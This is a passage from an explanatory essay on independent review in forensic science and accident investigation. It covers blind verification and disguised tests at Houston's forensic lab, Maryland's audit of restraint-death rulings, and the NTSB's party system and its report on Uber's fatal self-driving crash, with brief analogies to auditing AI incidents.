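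The criteria can conflict. A confession is highly relevant to a detective but also very likely to bias one, and the ratings don't determine where it belongs in the order. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) designed a worksheet, free to download from the forensic statistics centre CSAFE, to help laboratories adopt the method. Analysts use it to record each piece of information, when they considered it, and how they rate it on the three criteria. The record is useful, but an analyst who fills in the worksheet herself has to read each item to rate it. A case manager could rate the items first and release them to her in order.

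### What a blind second examination adds

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how firearms examinations are checked in Houston. In an ordinary check, the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification the laboratory hides them and a manager compares the two results. If the results differ, the examiners discuss their reasons, and if they still can't agree, a third examiner does the work independently.

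Hiding the first examiner's notes from the second isn't always enough to keep verification blind. If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can infer what the first one found from the request itself. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to send some non-matches and inconclusive results too.

A simple formula shows how much blinding could help. Let p be the probability that an examiner is wrong. The checker copies the first result with probability c, and otherwise works independently with the same error rate. The probability that both are wrong is

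p[c + (1 − c)p]

The first examiner has to be wrong, which has probability p. The checker then repeats the error either by copying it (c) or by working independently and getting it wrong anyway ((1 − c)p). With an error rate of 10%, the results are:

| Probability that the checker copies | Probability that both are wrong | Errors that survive in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 64 |
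| 0.3 | 0.037 | 37 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 |

These inputs are invented, and nobody appears to have measured c in a working laboratory. Before the Mayfield error, the FBI's second examiners almost never declined to verify a match, which could mean that they often copied the first examiners' conclusions or that the first examiners were nearly always right.

The formula also assumes that a checker who doesn't copy is no more likely to be wrong when the first examiner was wrong. In practice, if one expert misreads a blurred print, another may well misread it too. Suppose that every examiner gets 800 easy cases out of 1,000 right and is wrong half the time on the other 200. The overall error rate is still 10%, but two independent examiners would both be wrong in 50 cases instead of 10. Blinding a checker who had been copying 60% of the time would reduce the surviving errors from 80 to 50, a much smaller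 gain than the table shows.

An error also goes unnoticed only if both examiners give the same wrong answer. Two mistaken examiners always will if the only possible answers are "match" and "no match". If one wrongly reports a match and the other wrongly reports an inconclusive result, they disagree, and the laboratory has another chance to catch the error. But the disagreement only helps if the laboratory resolves it correctly, and a senior examiner may talk a junior colleague out of the right answer.

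*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence that independent examiners catch each other's errors. The President's Council based its estimates of false matches on this study and one other. In the study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. Five examiners made six false matches in total, and nobody else who saw the same pair made the same mistake, so an independent second examination would probably have caught all six.

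Missed matches were far more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of examiners did this at least once. A second examination would have caught most of these errors but not all, because different examiners sometimes wrongly excluded the same pair. This is consistent with some prints being hard for everyone.

The researchers compared answers that volunteers had given separately, so nobody in the study verified anyone else's work. The volunteers also knew they were taking part in research. Six false matches are too few to show that examiners rarely make the same one.

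Existing checks may catch fewer errors than they should. Gardner, Kelley and Pan, in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, studied a competence test for fingerprint examiners and found that verification was "largely ineffective in reducing errors". The prints were of high quality and the examiners thought the test relatively easy, so hard prints that misled both examiner and checker are probably not the whole explanation. Checkers may also have gone along with the first examiner's answer.

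In Houston, the two firearms examiners initially reached different conclusions in eight of the first 40 blind verifications. They agreed after discussion every time, without needing a third examiner. A disagreement rate of 20% suggests the checkers were making their own judgments. But Hundl and colleagues give no comparable rate for non-blind checks, and they don't report which examiner changed position or whether the final answer was right.

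### Houston's disguised test cases

Houston's fake cases measure whether the laboratory gets the right answer when its staff believe a case is real, which is a different purpose from that of blind verification. In most competence tests, staff know they are being tested and may take more care. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests.

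The laboratory's Quality Division, which is separate from the sections it tests, creates the fake cases. It invents a suspect, gets a real incident number from the police, and sends the evidence through the police property room. Several officers have agreed to let it request analyses in their names. An examiner who spots a fake case gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who wrongly flags a real case as fake pays a dollar. By 2018, the target was a number of fake cases equal to about 5% of each section's completed work.

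Hundl and colleagues report the results from September 2015 to the end of 2018:

| Type of work | Disguised cases completed | Spotted by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 |

Staff spotted about 6% of the fakes. Some had paperwork in suspiciously neat handwriting, so Quality Division staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. A firearms examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The true detection rate may be higher, since an examiner who is unsure may not report a suspicion.

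The laboratory judged every completed case satisfactory, but by a generous definition. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request to examine the packaging for fingerprints, then went ahead with an analysis that made that examination impossible. The case still passed because they had identified the drug, though the laboratory added another check for such requests. The Quality Division itself caused some of the surprising results, for example by contaminating a cocaine sample with methamphetamine.

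The firearms results show that a record without errors can prove little. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 disguised test cases up to June 2021. Examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a correct answer (about 43%), and the laboratory didn't count any of these as errors. (The paper gives 40.3% because it uses a larger total that includes items unfit for comparison.) Many inconclusive answers were reasonable, because the laboratory had deliberately included damaged or poorly marked bullets.

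Only 143 of the comparisons involved items from different guns, and examiners gave a definite answer in just 37 of these. If those 37 answers were independent, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. Many came from the same cases, so they aren't fully independent and the uncertainty is greater. Each answer was also the joint conclusion of two examiners, so the results describe the laboratory's system rather than one person's accuracy.

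The fingerprint section's record was similar but not as good. CSAFE describes a study of 376 prints in 144 disguised cases over two and a half years. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports that examiners made no false matches, but that other types of error were more common.

The programme had submitted 4,078 cases by its tenth anniversary, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *September 12, 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). That year it also helped confirm a manufacturing fault in supplies from Qiagen, which had disrupted the laboratory's DNA work. An ordinary test of an examiner's skill might well have missed this fault because the examiner didn't cause it.

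In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and several Houston staff re-analysed the firearms data to find out whether examiners behave differently when they realise a case is a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners who realised they were being tested were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". If this is right, studies that tell examiners they are being tested, such as Ulery's, may make them look more cautious than they are at work, and so understate how often they make false matches. Dror argued in a letter that the finding "refutes the validity" of such studies.

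That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Only three of the 11 examiners had spotted fakes in each type of firearms comparison, and who spotted them was not randomly assigned. A bullet that looks wrong for a real case may also be harder to compare, which would produce more inconclusive answers whether or not the examiner suspected a test. Other researchers have raised concerns about the paper, and by March 2026 the journal that published it had opened an investigation.

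Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory's own staff, who have an interest in a good record. In the firearms section, the managers made the fake evidence and graded the answers. To its credit, the laboratory published enough detail for outsiders to see the weaknesses, but the results would be more convincing if an outside body prepared and graded some of the cases.

### Examiners who need the context

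Some forensic scientists worry that an examiner who doesn't know the background of a case will choose the wrong test or miss something important. Krane and colleagues agreed that analysts need some background, so in their proposal a case manager knows the whole file and can supervise the testing up to the point of interpretation. Sequential unmasking also delays relevant information rather than withholding it permanently.

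Sequential unmasking works well for comparisons, where an analyst can interpret the DNA from the knife handle before she sees the suspect's profile. It is less suitable for searches, since the digital examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment found the most evidence when they had heard about a possible motive. An examiner could search once without that information, record what she found, and search again after the case manager releases it. That should preserve most of the benefit of both approaches, but she would have to do much of the work twice.

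### Time, money and small laboratories

Krane and colleagues wrote that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost". That is plausible for DNA, where sequential unmasking mostly means interpreting one set of results before opening another. Blind verification takes more examiner time, because the second examiner can't use the first one's notes as a shortcut. The extra time is a serious problem in firearms work, since Texas has only 72 licensed examiners and a new one needs two years of training, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* packet of March 2026.

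The Houston Forensic Science Center limits the burden of blind verification by using it on only a sample of cases. Its *Board of Directors Meeting* packet of May 2026 lists 74 blind cases of all kinds completed in March and April, of which only three were blind verifications. A sample can show how often checkers disagree when they don't know the first answer, but it protects only the cases in the sample. A laboratory could instead reserve blind checks for cases where an error is most likely or would do the most harm, such as those that rely on a match from a large database search.

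The disguised tests cost less than one might expect. In 2018 supplies cost about $30,000, nearly all for toxicology, while the laboratory spent about $28,000 on ordinary competence tests from outside providers. Making the test evidence took roughly 5,000 hours over ten years, just over an hour per case. These figures leave out most of the staff's time, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time employees.

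A small laboratory may not be able to spare two people, and may have no separate quality division to create disguised test cases. Using a case manager is also difficult in a laboratory with two examiners, because they probably discuss every case. They could still use the worksheet, record their interpretation before opening the suspect's sample, and exchange cases with another laboratory for blind verification. Laboratories can also learn how to run disguised tests from one another, as Colorado's state laboratory did when it sent people to Houston.

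Staff resistance to blind testing may fade as staff gain experience with it. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found that those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them much more favourably than other examiners did. But laboratories with more willing staff may have been quicker to adopt the tests.

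### Measured and unmeasured benefits

In reply to the 2008 letter, the biologist Jeffrey Wells wrote that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, and that if laboratories adopted sequential unmasking, nobody would know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, then reviewed the experiments that Krane and colleagues had cited in their defence. Several had tested students, and one with 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias.

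Krane and colleagues answered that some of the "students" were working professionals. In a 1984 handwriting experiment, four of the 12 participants had already qualified to testify in court. Four of the six participants who received biasing information wrongly decided that the suspect had signed forged cheques, while all six who were shielded from it got the answer right. But the shielded group also compared handwriting from three suspects instead of one, so either difference could explain the result.

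Researchers have since done many more experiments on bias in forensic work, so Wells's first objection is now much weaker. His second still has force. No published study appears to compare error rates in casework with and without sequential unmasking. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* describes LSU-E as "based on empirically verified principles" and cites a successful replication of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings with 4,099 people in 19 countries. Those findings, which concern choices between gambles, support the premise that people are not fully rational, but they don't show that a particular order of evidence makes forensic examiners more accurate.

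The benefit of an independent second examination has better support, because Ulery and colleagues could count the errors it would have caught. But nobody has shown that a laboratory made fewer mistakes after switching from ordinary to blind verification. Houston's disguised cases have exposed gaps in procedure and helped to confirm a supplier's fault. Both of the laboratory's main papers also cite an analysis which suggests that blind testing can reduce error rates by as much as 46%, depending on how biased examiners are and what penalties they face. Houston's own results can't confirm this, because the laboratory has reported no unsatisfactory answers against which to measure an improvement.

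## The Maryland audit of deaths in custody

A blind second examination can also show whether an office has misjudged the same kind of case for years. In May 2025 the Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published an audit of 87 deaths during or soon after physical restraint, usually by police. The state medical examiner's office had ruled on all of them between 2003 and 2019, when David Fowler was its chief. Outside pathologists reviewed the same deaths without seeing the office's conclusions and found four times as many homicides as the office had.

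The audit grew out of the 2021 trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who murdered George Floyd. Fowler, by then retired, testified for the defence that the manner of Floyd's death was undetermined. More than 450 medical experts signed a letter accusing him of "obvious bias" and asking for a review of deaths in custody under his leadership.

### Cause of death and manner of death

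American medical examiners rule on both the cause and the manner of death. The cause is the injury, disease or combination of the two that killed the person. The manner is natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. A death from a gunshot wound could be a suicide, a homicide or an accident, depending on how the shooting happened. Medical examiners in other countries rarely rule on manner and leave it to the legal authorities.

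A 2002 guide from the National Association of Medical Examiners (NAME) defines homicide as a death from another person's volitional act "to cause fear, harm, or death". The person need not have meant to kill, and a homicide ruling is not a finding that anyone committed a crime. But it attributes the death to somebody's act, which makes it much like a finding of responsibility. According to the news article *Forensic failures*, prosecutors find it almost impossible to bring charges without a homicide ruling.

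Restraint deaths often have several causes, as the invoice fraud did. A man with heart disease and cocaine in his blood may die while officers hold him face down, and any one of the three factors might have been necessary for his death. Under the guide's "but-for" rule, his death was not natural if he would have lived without the restraint, however ill he was. The examiner does not have to work out how much each factor contributed.

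Fowler's office often declined to decide the manner of death because it did not know how much each cause had contributed. In a 2003 case it wrote that restraint "did play a role" but that nobody knew how large a role, and it ruled the manner undetermined. The audit's designers argue that the but-for rule requires a homicide ruling in such cases. The passages they quote from the guide are less strict, and use the rule only to separate natural deaths from unnatural ones. The guide says that examiners "may" choose homicide when police restraint is involved, and it warns that there is often no right answer. An examiner could therefore have argued for accident in some cases. Routine use of "undetermined" is harder to defend, because the guide reserves it for cases in which no manner is more convincing than the others.

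### Choosing the cases and the reviewers

The audit's designers, a team of experts in forensic medicine and psychology, started with a list of 1,313 deaths in custody. They searched it for words such as "prone", "handcuff" and "delirium" and asked for the files on 142 cases. The office could supply 136 complete files, and the team added three cases from public databases. The team then removed deaths without an autopsy and deaths clearly unrelated to restraint, which left 87.

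The list included the office's rulings, so the people choosing the cases could see them. The team limited its discretion by setting criteria and having a medical expert and a social scientist read each file, but choosing the cases without seeing the rulings would have been more convincing.

To find reviewers, the Attorney General's office wrote to 15 professional organisations and received 36 complete applications. It rejected 13 applicants because of conflicts of interest or other concerns, including a personal relationship with Fowler, past work with his office and too little experience. Officials interviewed the other 23 and hired 12 forensic pathologists, seven from the United States and five from abroad, with an average of 14 years' experience. The state paid them by the hour. It invited NAME to join the design team, but NAME declined.

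### What the reviewers could see

Three reviewers, at least one American and at least one foreign, examined each case separately. Before they started, the audit team removed the office's rulings and interpretations from the file but left its factual observations. The team also removed names and any clue to the dead person's race, including hair and eye colour.

Each reviewer recorded a cause and manner of death before opening the autopsy photographs, which showed skin colour. They could then revise both rulings, and they changed the manner in nine of 255 reviews. If the three reviewers disagreed about manner, they met by video for half an hour to try to agree, but did not have to reach a unanimous answer. They learned how the office had ruled only after these steps, and then said whether its rulings were reasonable.

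The team could not hide whether police had been involved, because details such as handcuffs made it clear. An audit of AI incident findings would have a similar problem, since the tools and file names in a transcript often reveal whose agent it was.

The reviewers also knew whose rulings they would be checking and what his critics suspected, because the application form asked whether they had signed the letter about Fowler's testimony. They could guess that the hidden ruling was probably not homicide. The designers could have tested the effect of this knowledge by mixing in restraint deaths from another state. That would also have shown whether Maryland's rulings were unusual, which the audit cannot establish without a comparison.

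### Four times as many homicides

| Manner of death | Medical examiner's office | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 48 |
| Accident | 9 | 11 |
| Natural | 7 | 1 |
| Undetermined | 59 | 14 |
| No agreement | – | 13 |

The reviewers agreed with all 12 of the office's homicide rulings and judged 36 more deaths to be homicides. The state describes these 36 findings as unanimous, but the reviewers reached the same answer separately in only 21 cases and agreed on the other 15 after discussion. Nobody recorded the discussions, so it is impossible to tell whether reviewers changed their minds because of better arguments or more forceful colleagues.

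All three reviewers agreed from the start in 38 of the 87 cases (44%). If they had chosen at random, in the proportions the whole panel used, they would have agreed in about 21%. Individual reviewers found homicide in anywhere from 31% to 82% of their cases, so the answer in a single case depended partly on who reviewed it. The overall result is much more reliable, because even the reviewer least inclined to find homicide did so more than twice as often as the office. American and foreign reviewers did not differ significantly, so unfamiliarity with the American categories is an unlikely explanation.

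Reviewers sometimes disagreed with a ruling but still thought it reasonable. In 49 of the 87 cases, at least two of the three reviewers considered the office's manner of death reasonable. But in 30 of the 36 additional homicides, at least two reviewers called the office's ruling unreasonable.

### Race and police involvement

The audit compared deaths by race and by who had applied the restraint, but not by technique, which many files described poorly. The differences were clearest among the 48 deaths that the reviewers ruled homicides.

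| Group | Homicides according to the reviewers | Of these, homicides according to the office |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16 | 7 (44%) |
| Black | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Restrained by police | 35 | 5 (14%) |
| Restrained by others, such as security guards | 13 | 7 (54%) |

The reviewers' own bias is unlikely to explain the racial gap, because they rarely changed their rulings after seeing the photographs. But the numbers are small. If race made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 3% of the time, and the audit ran more than a dozen such tests. Police had restrained 83% of the non-White people in the audit and 67% of the White people. The audit tested race and police involvement separately, so one gap may account for part of the other.

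The gap by police involvement is larger, but the reviewers knew when police had applied the restraint. The designers acknowledge that the office may have favoured police, that the reviewers may have been biased against police, or both. The office mentioned restraint or something similar in its cause of death in 49% of cases involving police and 74% of the others. This comparison does not depend on the reviewers, and it supports the explanation that the office favoured police. However, the difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the two groups of deaths may have differed in other ways.

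According to CBS News, Jeff Kukucka, the psychologist who managed the audit, said that the audit's retrospective nature "makes it impossible to know" whether bias had affected the rulings. Some news coverage was less careful. The Associated Press' *Dozens of deaths in police custody were misclassified in autopsies* (2025) stated that, according to the review, medical examiners under Fowler had "displayed racial and pro-police bias".

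### Fowler's reasoning and later medical standards

Fowler does not appear to have published a reply to the audit, but his testimony about Floyd shows how he reasoned. According to The Baltimore Banner, he told the jury that Floyd had died largely because of heart problems, and that fentanyl, methamphetamine and possibly car exhaust had contributed. He considered the manner of death undetermined because of this mixture of factors.

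The best defence of Fowler's office is that medicine has changed. In 42 of the 87 cases, the office's cause of death mentioned "excited delirium" or a similar term. According to this theory, which dates from 1985, extreme agitation could itself kill. Fowler and others at the office endorsed it in two papers in the late 2000s. The office ruled 39 of these 42 deaths undetermined and one a homicide, while the reviewers ruled 25 of them homicides. But the American Medical Association did not reject the theory until 2021, and NAME followed in 2023. Some of the main research on the danger of pressing on someone lying face down also appeared after 2019. The reviewers worked in 2024, so part of the disagreement reflects later knowledge, as several of them acknowledged in their comments.

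Later knowledge cannot explain all of the disagreement. The office ruled only 12 of the 87 deaths homicides, although it named restraint in the cause of death in 40. So in at least 28 cases it accepted that restraint had played a part but chose another manner of death, even though the homicide guide had existed since 2002.

The dates in the audit's case list also fit poorly with a gradual change in standards. If the office's examiners had been learning what later pathologists knew, they should have agreed with the reviewers most often in the final years. Of the deaths that the reviewers ruled homicides, the office had also ruled homicide in two of 20 from 2003 to 2010, eight of 15 from 2011 to 2013, and two of 13 from 2014 to 2019.

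### Closeness to the police

Maryland's medical examiners work for the health department, so they had no direct financial or organisational stake in protecting police, but they depended on police for evidence. In 75 of the 87 files, at least one reviewer found too little information about how long the restraint had lasted, and the people who knew were often the officers who had applied it. One reviewer suspected that police determined how deep an investigation went. An examiner who hears mainly the officers' account may come to share their view even without wanting to please them.

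A ruling of "undetermined" also protects the medical examiner. One reviewer called it "the safest call for the ME as no one is responsible". An office that wanted to avoid controversy would have had the most reason to use it when police were involved, even if its examiners had no sympathy for the police.

The pattern in Maryland is what one would expect if closeness to the police had influenced the rulings, but the audit cannot show whether it came from an interest in good relations, unconscious bias, or a habit of diagnosing excited delirium. The effect on the families and the public was similar whichever explanation is right. If an AI developer's investigators repeatedly reported that they could not determine a cause, an outside audit might likewise reveal the pattern but not the reason for it.

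### The experiment with 133 pathologists

Unlike an audit of old cases, an experiment can isolate the effect of a piece of information. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions* (2021), Dror and colleagues asked 133 forensic pathologists to rule on the death of a child. The case had two versions with the same injuries and medical history. In one, the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend. In the other, the child was White and in the care of a grandmother. The pathologists ruled homicide more often in the first version.

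The researchers changed race and carer together, and they conceded in the magazine *For the Defense* that they could not tell which had mattered. They also rejected the charge, made in several letters, that they had tried to portray the participants as racists, arguing that a person can make a biased judgement without being prejudiced.

It is harder to say whether the carer's identity was irrelevant. Pathologists need to know the circumstances of a death to rule on its manner, and Dror agrees in *Cognitive bias*, a submission to the National Academies, that they "require context to do their job". If some carers are more likely than others to harm a child, a pathologist might think it reasonable to consider this. But even if the statistics are correct, a jury would then hear about the boyfriend twice, once as a fact and once as an undisclosed part of an apparently medical opinion. Nobody has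 offered a comparable reason for considering race, so the audit could hide it from the reviewers without withholding anything they needed.

The dispute involved people on both sides of the audit. Fowler was one of 23 people who signed Speth, Avedschmidt and colleagues (2021), a commentary on the experiment. The journal put it online on September 9, 2021, the day that Maryland named Dror to the audit's design team. Dror left before the main phase, but Kukucka, Dror's co-author on the experiment, later ran the data collection and analysis. Neither ruled on any of the deaths, and a view about bias is not a financial interest. But before he helped interpret the results, Kukucka had publicly argued that pathologists were prone to bias, so an analysis by someone outside the dispute would have been a useful check.

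### What Maryland did next

On the day the audit came out, Governor Wes Moore ordered the Attorney General to decide whether any of the cases deserved a new investigation. The Attorney General's office is reviewing 41 deaths: the 36 additional homicides and five where two of the three reviewers had favoured homicide. Its *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025) describes missing files, a lack of dedicated funding, and a local prosecutor's office that had not replied to its requests. The Attorney General also represents some of the state agencies involved, so the office separated the lawyers who do that work from those reviewing the deaths.

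By November 10, 2026, the office had closed at least five reviews without reopening a case. WCBM's *Maryland OAG finds no basis to reopen investigation into 2006 death* (2026) reports on one of these, the review of Thomas Rawls's death. Another concerned James Adell, who died in 2013 after officers held him face down. In its statement on Adell (2026), the office found too little evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. This is consistent with the two reviewers' ruling that his death was a homicide, because they could make that ruling without finding a crime or meeting that standard of proof.

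The medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 rulings by September 2026. In May a health department spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that this was because the Attorney General was still reviewing the cases. But the Attorney General is looking for evidence of crimes, and a decision not to prosecute will not settle whether the rulings on manner of death were correct. The office also has its own reason to hesitate, because Pamela Southall, its acting chief when the audit appeared, had helped write a paper endorsing excited delirium.

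Since September 2023, the office has required an independent review of every death in police custody, according to Maryland's Office of Legislative Audits (2026). A state task force is considering a permanent committee to review rulings on these deaths and a second audit of past rulings, Forensic Magazine reports. The task force's findings are due by December 31, 2026.

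## The US National Transportation Safety Board and the companies it relies on

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, relies on aircraft makers, airlines and car companies, much as Maryland's medical examiners relied on police for a lot of their evidence about deaths in custody. The NTSB tries to use the companies' knowledge without letting them decide the cause. Some people who want a government investigator for AI incidents take it as their model.

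### A board that can demand evidence but not punish

Congress created the board in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974. Elias (2006), in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, explains that the separation matters because an investigation may call the department's own rules and supervision into question, and the public might not trust an investigator that belonged to the department.

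The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate must confirm them. Members serve five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one political party. Staff investigate and draft the report, but the members vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024).

The board can subpoena records and witnesses. It can't change a safety rule or punish a company for causing an accident, so it has to persuade regulators and companies to follow its recommendations. By 2006 it had issued more than 12,000 recommendations. Elias reports that about 83% of them had led to acceptable improvements, though some took years.

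The board puts its factual reports in a public file called a docket. Federal law bars the use of any part of its final report in lawsuits for damages over the accident. The protection may be narrower in practice, since Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reported that lawyers could use everything except the statement of probable cause. In the data-breach market, by contrast, lawyers often stop investigators from writing a report at all. An airline can't keep the facts of a crash private that way, but it has less reason to fear that a jury will hear the board's conclusion.

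### How the party system works

The board has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport. It can't employ a specialist in every aircraft, so it borrows them from the companies involved, which it calls parties. NTSB's *The Party System* describes the procedure:

1. The board chooses organisations that can supply technical expertise. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has an automatic right to take part in aviation cases.
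2. The parties' experts join groups that gather facts. A board investigator leads each group, and the experts report to the board while they serve.
3. The group's leader writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the board puts it in the docket.
4. The board's staff analyse the facts without the parties. A party can propose its own finding of cause, but the board publishes the proposal.
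5. The members discuss the final report at a public meeting, where the parties can't speak to them.

Parties to an NTSB investigation can't send lawyers. The agreement they sign with the board also excludes anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation, and the rule, as published on FindLaw, lists loss of party status as a possible penalty. These exclusions keep out people whose job is to win a lawsuit, but the company still has an interest in winning it. Doug Herlihy, a former board investigator, told Salon that parties prepared for litigation while taking part in investigations. He answered "All the time" when asked whether he had met deliberate delays or misleading statements.

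Supporters of the system argue that the parties' interests cancel out. An airline would rather blame the aircraft, the manufacturer would rather blame the pilots, and each has experts who can spot the other's evasions. This is a good argument when the parties are opponents, but it fails when they share an interest or when only one of them knows a piece of evidence exists.

After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, investigators wanted to know whether equipment near the Boeing 747's centre fuel tank could have heated the fuel into flammable vapour. Boeing told the board it had no studies on the question. It did have one, but getting it released took three years and involved a Senate subcommittee chairman and a freedom-of-information request. Boeing blamed poor communication between its commercial and military divisions. That may be true, but the board's subpoena power was little help while it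 didn't know what to ask for. Other cases support relying on companies. When Boeing's own tests later revealed a fault in the 737's rudder, it told the board, even though the repairs cost well over $100 million.

### The RAND study and the order of causes

The dispute over Flight 800 led the board's chairman to commission a study from the research institute RAND. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most cases, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation or people's trust in it. They also thought that poor training and equipment seriously threatened the board's ability to lead investigations. Training matters because investigators who know less than the parties' experts can't easily tell when those experts are wrong.

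RAND advised the board to keep the system but to include experts from government laboratories and universities as full participants. Six years later, Elias found that these outsiders still mostly played a supporting role. The board had paid for RAND's study, which is a reason for some caution about its generally favourable verdict, though RAND also made substantial criticisms.

Companies can also try to influence the board after the fact-finding ends. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York after its tail fin broke off. The pilot's use of the rudder, the airline's training and the design of the Airbus rudder controls all contributed. The board's chairman at the time of the report said that American and Airbus had both put intense pressure on members over its wording. She said that lobbying had delayed investigations but had never changed a result.

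The members then voted, with two dissenting, to reverse their staff's recommended order of factors, which gave more weight to Airbus's design and less to American's training. Those in favour argued that the new order fitted the report's recommendations, which were about the rudder. The dissenters thought a statement of cause should follow the evidence and not the recommendations. Nothing in Elias's account shows that lobbying decided the vote. The members all accepted the same causes and disagreed only about their order, but in the invoice case that order would decide who paid.

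### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed.

The next day, the Tempe police chief watched the car's video and told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault. "It's very clear it would have been difficult to avoid this collision", she said, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) repeated her account, along with the driver's statement that the collision had happened "like a flash".

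The board took 20 months to publish its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators found that the video made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. When police returned at the same hour with an officer standing in for her, the officer driving the car could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. The officer at the wheel was moving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg from that distance. But the investigators worked out that the safety driver had a clear view of her for at least 5.6 seconds.

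The driver told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that drivers use to log events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. Uber's camera recorded her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds.

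The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

The car's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, without alerting the driver. It had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

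Nearly all of this came from Uber's own records. The investigators could check Uber's record of the car's speed and movements against data from Volvo, which had built the car, and the two matched. But Volvo's equipment had not recorded how Uber's software interpreted its sensor data, so the investigators had to rely on Uber for that. METR and Redwood Research were in a similar position at OpenAI, where one set of company records helped them check another.

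Volvo also supplied evidence that served its own interests. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and reported that its braking system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The board disclosed that the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

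### How the board divided the blame

The board says it doesn't assign blame, but its reports name one probable cause and then list contributing factors, and readers can hardly avoid taking this as a ranking.

| | What the board found | Place in the statement of cause | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Her phone distracted her throughout the trip | Probable cause | None |
| Uber | It assessed risks poorly, rarely checked on drivers and did too little to keep them attentive | Contributing | One |
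| Herzberg | She crossed away from a crosswalk, impaired by drugs | Further contributing | None |
| Arizona | Its transport department supervised testing too loosely | Further contributing | Two |
| Federal car-safety regulator | It did not require or evaluate companies' safety assessments | Not named | Two |

The case for listing the driver first among the causes is that she knew Uber banned phones, had a clear view, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching. A finding of user error needs this kind of evidence.

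But in the same report, the board called the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times. In the year before the crash, Uber's occasional video checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Yet in autumn 2017 Uber had removed the second employee from each car, and it apparently never reviewed this driver's videos. If the lapse was typical, another driver might well have made the same mistake, and Uber's decision to depend on one unsupervised person deserves at least as much weight as her lapse. In 2000, RAND had recommended a "more expansive statement of causation", which would have suited this case.

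The ranking probably affected the driver's reputation more than safety. All six of the board's recommendations went to organisations, including an association of state vehicle regulators. Investigators had also told Uber what they were finding, and it made many changes before the report appeared. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second employee in the car and Volvo's emergency braking.

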